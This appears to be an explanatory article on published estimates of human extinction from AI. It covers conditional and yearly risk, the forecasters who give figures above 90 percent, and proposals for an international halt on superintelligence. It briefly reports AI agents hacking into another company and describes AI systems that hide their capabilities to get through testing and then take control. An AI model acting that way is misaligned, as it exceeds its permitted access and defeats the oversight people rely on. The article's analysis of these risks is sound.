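# Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, and the case for a figure above 90 percent if there is no policy response

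## What does a probability of extinction from AI mean?

A probability of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is someone's estimate of the chance that AI systems will cause the death of every human being. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have published such estimates for years, ranging from nearly zero to above 99 percent. People in the field often informally call this probability p(doom), where "p" stands for probability and "doom" for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. It remained forum and laboratory shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model and well-known scientists began to warn the public.

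These estimates reached a far larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", as The National reported in *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

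The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He then wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Outlook India, in *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, also quoted his admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also backed Coxon and added that more senior employees are more worried.

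The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, appeared on the BBC programme Newsnight. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether he too saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hinton answered that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also thought it "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1 percent, as NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

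### Credence and frequency

Separating two kinds of probability, frequency and credence, helps reconcile Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk with his rejection of 1 percent as too low. A frequency is a count over many similar cases. An insurer that quotes the chance of a house burning down this year, for example, has records of many thousands of houses and the fires among them. A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, and it can be about an event that has never happened and can happen only once. Someone whose credence in an event is 10 percent thinks it exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of ten. Credences have to obey some rules. For instance, nobody can consistently think extinction within ten years more likely than extinction within twenty. But the rules do not determine which number to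 start from, and a person may feel sure that 1 percent is too low without being able to choose between 10 and 20.

A probability of extinction from AI can only be a credence. The online explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives two reasons: there is no record of how many civilisations like ours have died out, and there is no way to divide the possible futures into equally likely cases, as one can with the six faces of a die. In place of that record, optimists sometimes cite past predictions of doom. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, they point to predictions about nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, which failed because people adjusted and fixed the problems. The two sides dispute whether AI belongs with these cases. The set also could not include a case of human extinction,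 because nobody would be alive to add it.

Some critics would prefer that nobody publish such numbers. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that when Anthropic's alignment lead says "10%", most non-technical people take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction from AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number is not based on science or research. Hinton replied in October in a Guardian interview, which the Chinese site DoNews covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"). He said he was not predicting anything and wanted people to understand that the risk is serious, as they would if they heard that a car had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who themselves give very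 high figures, make a similar point in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page warns that p(doom) numbers may be nowhere near reality and advises readers to treat them as reports of an emergency.

Gold is right that the figure is not a measurement, and Hinton does not present it as one. But a government that leaves AI companies alone acts on some belief about the size of the risk, as does one that shuts them down, even if nobody states that belief as a number. Gold's objection is strongest against very high or very low figures. Inside a laboratory, as Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A figure of 90 percent cannot express that uncertainty, because it leaves very little room for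 all the ways things might go well. A figure of 0.01 percent cannot express it either, so both figures need a supporting argument in a way that 10 percent does not.

### What an estimate has to specify

Two people who both answer "10 percent" may be answering different questions. A usable estimate specifies the event, the period, the conditions it assumes, and whether it is an inside view or an all-things-considered estimate. Hubinger specified the event and the period, but not the conditions or which kind of estimate he was giving.

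Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, the death of all humans. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, could happen with billions of people still alive. An engineered pandemic that killed a large part of humanity but left survivors who rebuilt would be a catastrophe, but neither extinction nor disempowerment. So when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", he is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger. In *My views on “doom”*, Paul Christiano (2023) separates dying from having a bad future and sees a good chance of bad futures in which people survive. He gave about a 50 percent chance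 that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes.

The description of the event also includes its cause. Hubinger was talking about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. He explained in a later post, which Western Standard quoted in *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, that he worries about it arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He considers the risk from the chatbots of 2026 low. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In a system of modest ability, it causes accidents and security breaches. In the summer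 of 2026, for example, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times recounted. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to take control of the world. People could also use an obedient AI to design a deadly virus. Extinction by that route normally counts towards a figure for extinction from AI, but not towards one for extinction from misaligned AI.

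Hubinger's ten-year period ends in September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" comes no later than December 2030. The two periods are easy to confuse, and a summary above the Los Angeles Times article attached the 10 percent to "this decade". Hinton used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *“AI教父”辛顿* ("'Godfather of AI' Hinton", 2026). Yet DoNews took a figure of 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades from his October interview. This is higher than the figure he endorsed on Newsnight, but it may be the milder claim because it covers a longer period.

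Hubinger attached no conditions to his figure, so it presumably already allows for whatever he expects governments and companies to do, though he did not say so. A conditional probability, by contrast, is the probability of an event assuming that something else is true. Suppose a railway cancels a commuter's train on one day in ten. She is late for work on 80 percent of those days and on 5 percent of other days. Her probability of being late given a cancellation is 80 percent, but her overall probability of being late is 12.5 percent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). It would be badly wrong to quote 80 percent as her chance of being late tomorrow, unless the railway had already cancelled tomorrow's train.

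A figure above 90 percent "if there is no policy response" is conditional in the same way. A policy response here is deliberate action by governments, or by companies acting together, that stops, slows or changes the development of advanced AI. Someone who puts extinction at 95 percent without a response and 10 percent with one, and who thinks a response is as likely as not, would put it at 52.5 percent overall, so their answer depends on which question they are asked. Some conditional statements come without an overall figure. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote in two sentences quoted by Axios that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die if that happens. Neither sentence gives a probability that people will build superintelligence without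 that alignment, so they don't give an overall chance of death.

A person's probability of extinction can be an inside view or an all-things-considered estimate. An inside view comes from their own model of the problem, before they allow for errors in the model or for other people's opinions. An all-things-considered estimate includes those allowances. Hinton has given a much higher figure for his own impression than for his considered view. Hubinger's word "personally" separates his opinion from his employer's but leaves unclear which kind of estimate he meant. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, made the same separation when it stressed that Anthropic has not officially assigned a 10 percent probability to extinction.

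Hubinger's estimate was "more than 10 percent", but headlines about "a 10% chance" left out "more than". Those words make 10 percent a minimum and set no maximum, so people with much higher estimates could agree with the statement. Soares is one of them. He puts the chance that humanity does not have a decade left above 50 percent, as Business Today reported in *‘AI could end humanity in...’*.

### Converting a figure into a yearly risk

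Figures for different periods are easier to compare as yearly risks. The simplest conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. Dividing a large figure by the number of years understates the yearly risk, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years. For example, dividing a 90 percent risk over ten years by ten gives 9 percent a year, but a yearly risk of 9 percent produces a total risk of only 61 percent over ten years.

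The correct method goes through survival. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability of extinction over the whole period, which gives:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

If the probability of extinction within ten years is 10 percent, the chance of survival is 0.90. The tenth root of 0.90 is about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1 percent. The other rows below use the same formula.

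| Probability of extinction | Period | Constant yearly risk | Total if that yearly risk lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | thirty years | 0.35 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 10 percent | ten years | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | September 2026 to the end of 2030 | 2.4 percent | 22 percent |
| 90 percent | ten years | 21 percent | 90 percent |
| 70 percent | three years | 33 percent | 98 percent |

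Reading "the next decade" as "this decade" more than doubles the yearly risk that an estimate implies, because this decade has fewer years left. A 70 percent chance of extinction in three years implies a yearly risk more than 50 percent higher than a 90 percent chance in ten years does, even though it sounds milder. Raising a ten-year estimate from 10 to 90 percent raises the implied yearly risk about twentyfold.

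A constant yearly risk is a poor model for AI, though it suits hazards such as asteroid impacts, where a year without an impact barely changes the next year's risk. If the danger comes from superintelligence, as Hubinger thinks, the risk stays low until such a system exists or is close, and then rises steeply. His 10 percent could consist of eight years with hardly any risk and two years with about 5 percent each. The risk might later fall again if researchers solved alignment or governments stepped in.

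The assumption of a constant yearly risk also fails when someone is unsure how dangerous AI is. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive within the decade and kill everyone, and a 90 percent chance that AI poses almost no threat. Their figure for the decade is 10 percent, the same as under a constant risk of 1 percent a year. But people who survive the decade would face another 10 percent risk in the next one if the risk were constant, while on this person's view they would face almost none, because their survival would nearly rule out the dangerous possibility. The yearly figures in the table are therefore a common scale for comparing claims, and someone who says 90 percent in ten years need not believe that humanity has a 21 percent chance of dying out in the next twelve months.

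## Who gives figures above 90 percent, and what do they assume about policy?

Five well-known people have given figures above 90 percent: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Roman Yampolskiy, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark. Lists of p(doom) estimates put these figures side by side, although they are answers to different questions. Soares gave his on the explicit condition that humanity stays on its current path, and Tegmark's assumes a race to build very capable AI. The other three are usually quoted without any condition, so a reader cannot tell how much of each is a judgement about AI and how much is a judgement that governments will fail to act.

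### The five people and what they said

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. His most quoted figure comes from the opening of a New York Times profile, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. The reporter recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. The profile appeared on 12 September 2025, according to Currier (2025), but the opening does not date that first meeting. It also gives no condition for the estimate, such as the absence of a policy response, and no time period, though the remark presumably covers the reporter's natural lifetime.

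Three years earlier, on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky had gone further in writing, announcing that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and putting the chance of human survival at 0 percent. TIME (2023) noted that this was not an April Fools' joke. At the start of the post, quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". His 0 percent therefore already includes a forecast that people would not respond adequately.

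Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead makes the conditional claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It leaves open whether anyone will build it. Yudkowsky does not put a percentage on the claim, as International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) observed.

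Soares, MIRI's president, told The Times in the summer of 2025 that the probability was "at least 95%", but two news reports differ on which event he meant. In *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), the Armenian news site PanARMENIAN gave the figure as the probability of extinction if current trends continue, and quoted him comparing the present course to driving towards a cliff at 100 km/h. The Russian news agency TASS gave it as the probability that a superintelligence comes to see humanity as a nuisance, which would not by itself mean extinction. PanARMENIAN's version fits better with Soares's own words about leaving the current path, but neither report gives a time frame for the figure.

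He did give a period in an October 2026 interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, when he put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left above 50 percent (Geo News, *Ex-Google engineer stops saving for retirement, says AI could kill everyone*, 2026). He has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. Yet he does not think catastrophe is inevitable, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems and redirect research to narrow uses such as cancer research, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

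The figures for Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, run from 99.9 to 99.999999 percent. People usually quote them as a range, without a dated statement from him that specifies the event or the period. The chance of survival is one in a thousand at the lower end and one in 100 million at the upper, a 100,000-fold difference. Yampolskiy has said that a wiser humanity would stop building advanced AI until it knew how to do so safely, but that economic incentives and rivalry between countries will prevent this. His figure may therefore include a forecast of political failure, as Yudkowsky's did in 2022.

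Leahy, who co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI, gave 90 percent or more in a November 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In April 2025, Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher who co-founded that institute, estimated the chance that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. His figure is for disempowerment rather than extinction. He points to a 2025 study of weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones, in which oversight became less reliable as the gap between them widened.

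| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Date | Original statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 100 percent (survival at 0 percent) | Humanity does not survive | None | None | April 2022 | His own post, which Lawfare quotes |
| Yudkowsky | 99.5 percent | AI kills the reporter he is talking to | None | None | By September 2025 | Conversation, in the profile that DT Next reprinted |
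| Soares | At least 95 percent | Extinction | None | Current trends continue | Summer 2025 | Interview with The Times, which *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* quotes |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9 to 99.999999 percent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Undated | No dated original found |
| Leahy | 90 percent or more | "Doom", with no fuller definition | Unclear | Unclear | November 2024 | Interview with the Future of Life Institute |
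| Tegmark | More than 90 percent | Loss of control of the Earth | None | A race to AGI | April 2025 | His own public assessment |

Only Soares's figure is clearly for extinction and clearly conditional on no change of course. Nobody appears to have published a new figure above 90 percent with that explicit condition in 2026. MIRI takes a similar position but gives no number. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls extinction the default consequence of superintelligence and says MIRI would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away.

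### Lower figures with an explicit policy condition

Several researchers stated their policy assumptions more carefully in 2026 and gave lower figures. Marcus Williams, who works on OpenAI's safety oversight team, wrote on social media in September, the week Jacob Coxon resigned, that the danger of extinction in the next few years is very high unless governments regulate AI effectively or the big companies slow down together. Asked for a percentage, he said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a slowdown, according to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* ("Could the human world end in 3 years?"). He added that regulation and a slowdown are both still quite possible. If he thinks either would help, his overall probability must be below 70 percent.

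Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On 26 November 2026, he published an open letter to his family on X, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". He wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown", there is about a 50 percent chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030. Deccan Chronicle (*AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns*, 2026) and other outlets covered the letter. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also gave a 5 to 20 percent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027.

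Jurkovic and Williams are more pessimistic than they appear, because their figures cover short periods. Jurkovic's 50 percent covers a little over four years, which at a constant rate means about 16 percent a year, roughly half the rate that Williams's figure implies. Soares's 95 percent has no deadline, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate, and Williams may be at least as worried as Soares.

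Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that if people develop AI as quickly and easily as they can, the chance of an AI takeover is "something like a coin flip" (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*). In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20 percent (Fortune, 2023). The two figures don't show how much his estimate has changed, because the earlier one counted only takeovers with that many deaths and set no condition about speed, while the later one counts any takeover and assumes the fastest path.

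In that lecture, Christiano also gave an overall figure of maybe 20 percent that within a year we would be dead or enslaved because of misalignment, or unable to live normally because of collateral damage. He added that the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Most people who make conditional forecasts say only how bad things will be without a response, and let the audience assume that a response would fix the problem.

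David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who runs Evitable, a nonprofit working on AI risk, wrote in January 2026 that AI will surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years "absent a course correction". He thought extinction could then be more likely than not (Krueger, 2026). He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems, and believes other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

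### What "no policy response" can mean

These conditions differ in how much they rule out. Soares assumes that current trends continue, Williams that there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, and Jurkovic that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. For MIRI, the response that would matter is a global ban. The phrase "no policy response" can therefore describe at least four futures:

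- **No new measure at all.** Governments pass no law, and companies make no joint commitment.
- **No binding rule.** Companies may sign pledges or invite auditors, but nobody can force them to comply.
- **No slowdown.** There may be binding rules about testing, security or reporting, but development continues at the pace that competition sets.
- **No international halt.** A country might regulate heavily or even pause, but others carry on towards superintelligence.

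Each future on this list includes the ones above it. For example, "no international halt" still holds in a world with strict American licensing laws, but "no new measure at all" does not. A 95 percent risk given no international halt is therefore a much stronger claim than a 95 percent risk given no new measure. It implies that responses short of a halt, weighted by how likely each one is, barely reduce the risk on average.

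Journalists can accurately report different figures from the same forecaster, depending on how the policy assumption is worded. Suppose a forecaster expects no international halt. They give a 50 percent chance that governments do nothing, in which case the risk of extinction is 95 percent, and a 50 percent chance of strong national regulation, which would halve the risk to 47.5 percent. Their estimate of the risk is 95 percent given no new measure, but about 71 percent given no international halt (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 47.5).

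MIRI's staff reject the assumption that national regulation would halve the risk. They write in their briefing that domestic oversight will not be enough, even if a few close allies do the same, because a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. Someone who expects a slower or more local danger has less reason to accept this, because national regulators could then catch a dangerous system before it spread, and each country that adopted such rules would lower the total risk.

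A government can also respond in ways that do not slow development, so anyone who estimates the risk "with a policy response" has to say which response they mean. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposals that compete with a halt, including tight licensing, early access for people who defend against AI-enabled attacks, a single global development project, and racing ahead while holding rivals back. If an American president responded by heavily funding a national superintelligence project, that would be a deliberate change to the development of AI, but most of the people in the table would expect it to make things worse.

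### The response MIRI's researchers think necessary

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published their proposal in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they say may take decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, other states would join, and sanctions would pressure those that refused. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence.

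The agreement has to include both the United States and China because a pause by one would not last. The proposal estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

The main limit is on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

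| Computation for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

These limits are strict. In 2025, anybody could already download models whose training had exceeded the upper limit: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system and because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

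To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners do with them. This is feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and engineers would later try to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

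Counting chips cannot be enough, because better algorithms make a model more capable for the same amount of computation. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the limits harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers working on a new idea are harder to detect than a data centre, which takes up land and draws a great deal of power. If some of the banned research continued, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable systems every year.

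Scher and colleagues kept the same limits in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections and open some routes to authoritarian abuse, though fewer, they think, than the current course opens. They believe the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at the time, but that political will was missing and that delay would make verification harder. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since regulators in the nuclear industry and many other fields act on risks hundreds of times less likely, so the case for the plan does not depend on a figure like 95 percent.

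Other people who expect disaster on the current path want less than an open-ended halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent, according to *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, by the blogger gcoleman86. His group's "Plan A" would have the United States and China agree by 2029 to make their most advanced AI work fully transparent to each other, and would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its computing power. Kokotajlo calls the plan a wish rather than a forecast. Richard Ngo, who advised on it, has argued that it gives too little weight to domestic politics.

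### Do the events of 2026 count as a response?

Calls for a response grew much louder after Coxon resigned in September 2026. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models and that politicians began to discuss aggressive federal oversight. Klainerman considers the predictions of extinction irresponsible and expects a movement modelled on climate activism to demand an outright halt. He also points out that OpenAI kept racing towards superintelligence despite its own staff's warnings.

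OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses are not a policy response, because OpenAI acted alone and competitors could use the time to catch up.

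The White House accord of 29 September comes closer. President Trump and six technology companies signed it. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to press accounts. A few days earlier, Reuters reported, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel might help prevent a crisis and could lead to the negotiations MIRI wants, but it does not limit which AI systems anyone may train.

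So "no new measure at all" stopped being accurate in September 2026, but the other three descriptions still fitted. The accord is not binding, and neither it nor the dialogue sets a slower pace. The American government had rejected a slower pace, and Axios quoted the Treasury's position that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Los Angeles Times reported that officials in Washington and Sacramento were working on new guardrails, which could become binding without slowing AI development.

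Nothing in the statements of the following two months suggests that this changed. On 23 October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, and said that the outcome depends on how development proceeds. The tabloid RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) set his warning beside Trump's view that such deaths "won't happen". In late November Jurkovic was still asking for a substantial slowdown. The events of the autumn do not amount to the policy response that he, Soares and Williams had in mind in their forecasts.

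### Combining the two cases

The calculation for the commuter's train also works for extinction. Let E be extinction and r the probability of a policy response. Then:

P(E) = r × P(E given response) + (1 − r) × P(E given none)

One person can put the risk of extinction at 95 percent if there is no policy response and still give an overall figure near 60 percent. If they put the risk at 30 percent with a response and think a response is as likely as not, their overall probability is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 95 = 62.5 percent. The following table keeps the risk without a response at 95 percent and varies the risk with a response and the probability of a response.

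| Probability of a response | Overall, if a response leaves a 5 percent risk | Overall, if it leaves 30 percent | Overall, if it leaves 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 86 percent | 88.5 percent | 92.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 62.5 percent | 82.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 14 percent | 36.5 percent | 72.5 percent |

The right-hand column applies to someone who agrees with Christiano that realistic responses leave the risk exceptionally high. They would give a high overall figure even if they were nearly sure that governments would act. The left-hand column applies to someone who takes the policy response to be a global halt and trusts it to work. Most of their disagreement with other forecasters would be about politics, and an election could change their estimate more than a discovery about alignment could.

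An overall figure near 100 percent requires strong beliefs about politics as well as about AI. Suppose Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is an overall probability, extinction is certain without a policy response, and a response would cut the risk to 30 percent. The chance of a response can then be at most about 0.7 percent. To give a response a higher chance, he would have to believe that the likely responses would barely reduce the risk. Soares's 95 percent requires no such belief, because it is conditional on humanity staying on its current path.

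The formula also offers one way to reconcile Soares's two figures. If the risk is 95 percent without a response and 30 percent with one, an overall risk above 50 percent implies he thinks a response is less than 69 percent likely. But his later figure covers only ten years and the earlier one has no stated period, so he may instead think superintelligence could take longer than a decade. His public statements do not show which explanation is right.

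### Learning that nobody responded

A forecaster can assume there is no policy response in two ways, which can give very different probabilities. One is to suppose that governments do nothing whatever the circumstances. The other is to imagine learning, some years from now, that governments did nothing, and to consider what that suggests about the circumstances.

For example, a coastal town evacuates when forecasters expect a severe storm, so the storms without an evacuation are mostly weak and kill few people. A mayor who took this as proof that evacuations are unnecessary and cancelled them all would leave people in the path of the next severe storm.

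AI policy could work the same way. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or much less dangerous, and the risk of extinction without a policy response is 95 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. If governments withheld a response whichever kind it was, the risk would average 60 percent. Now suppose that dangerous AI usually gives alarming warning signs, so governments respond in 80 percent of the dangerous cases but only 20 percent of the milder ones. Someone who learns that governments did not respond should conclude that AI was probably the milder kind. The chance that it was the dangerous kind falls from 50 to 20 percent, and the risk of extinction is 39 percent (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 25).

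The formula for the overall probability uses the 39 percent because it averages over futures in which a response happens and futures in which it does not. Withholding a response does not make AI any safer, so a legislator deciding whether to act needs the 60 percent. Soares's warning about failing to leave the current path is advice to people who can still choose, so his 95 percent is most naturally read as the kind of figure a legislator needs. Putting it straight into the formula could overstate his overall probability.

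Inaction can also be evidence of greater danger. If intense competition both keeps governments from acting and makes companies careless, responses would be rarer in the dangerous cases. If the response rates in the example are reversed, to 20 percent in the dangerous cases and 80 percent in the milder ones, learning that nobody responded raises the estimated risk to 81 percent. The Treasury's argument about China is a reason for this kind of inaction, since it would apply however alarming the warning signs became.

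MIRI's staff doubt that the warning signs would track the danger at all. In MIRI's briefing, they argue that a superintelligent adversary would hide its full capabilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. On that view, a decade without warning signs would be little reassurance, and if governments were equally likely to respond whether or not AI was dangerous, learning that they had not responded would leave the risk at 60 percent. Some people in Washington do seem to be waiting for a sign, though. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network, told NPR that he saw an appetite there for working out which "alarm bell" would have to go off (Kaste, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*). If officials act once that alarm sounds, years without a response would be some evidence that it had not sounded, but only weak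 evidence that AI was safe.

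## How is an estimate calculated from a chain of steps?

Most of the people quoted so far gave a single number without showing how they reached it. Another way to produce an estimate is to list the events that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Readers can then see which probability they disagree with and substitute their own.

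The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He examined one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently lose control of them by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

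### Carlsmith's six steps

The systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and their model of the world is accurate enough to show what they would gain from power over people.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
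| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
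| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith based the first number on his own forecast of AI progress. On the second step, he left a 20 percent chance that collections of specialised systems would do most of the work without any of them planning in the relevant sense. He found the third step harder to judge. Developers who use machine learning search for a system that performs well on some measure rather than choosing its goals directly, so he expected it to be very difficult to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and Carlsmith thought training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. A system could hide its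 aims to get through testing, but only if it had reason to care about being deployed and nobody caught it.

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give warning before damage on that scale, and companies to try hard to avoid such expensive mistakes. He still put the fourth step at 65 percent, because many developers with very different levels of caution would be using these systems and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He put the fifth step at only 40 percent because people might contain even a trillion-dollar failure.

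Multiplying the numbers is legitimate only because each of them assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose two flights leave the same airport every morning, and each is late on 20 percent of days. Fog tends to delay both, so when the first is late, the second is late 80 percent of the time, and both are late on 16 percent of days. Multiplying 20 percent by 20 percent would give 4 percent, which is correct only if the delays are unrelated. The steps towards an AI catastrophe also have common causes. Serious damage is much more likely if developers are under pressure to use systems that only look safe, as the second and third steps assume.

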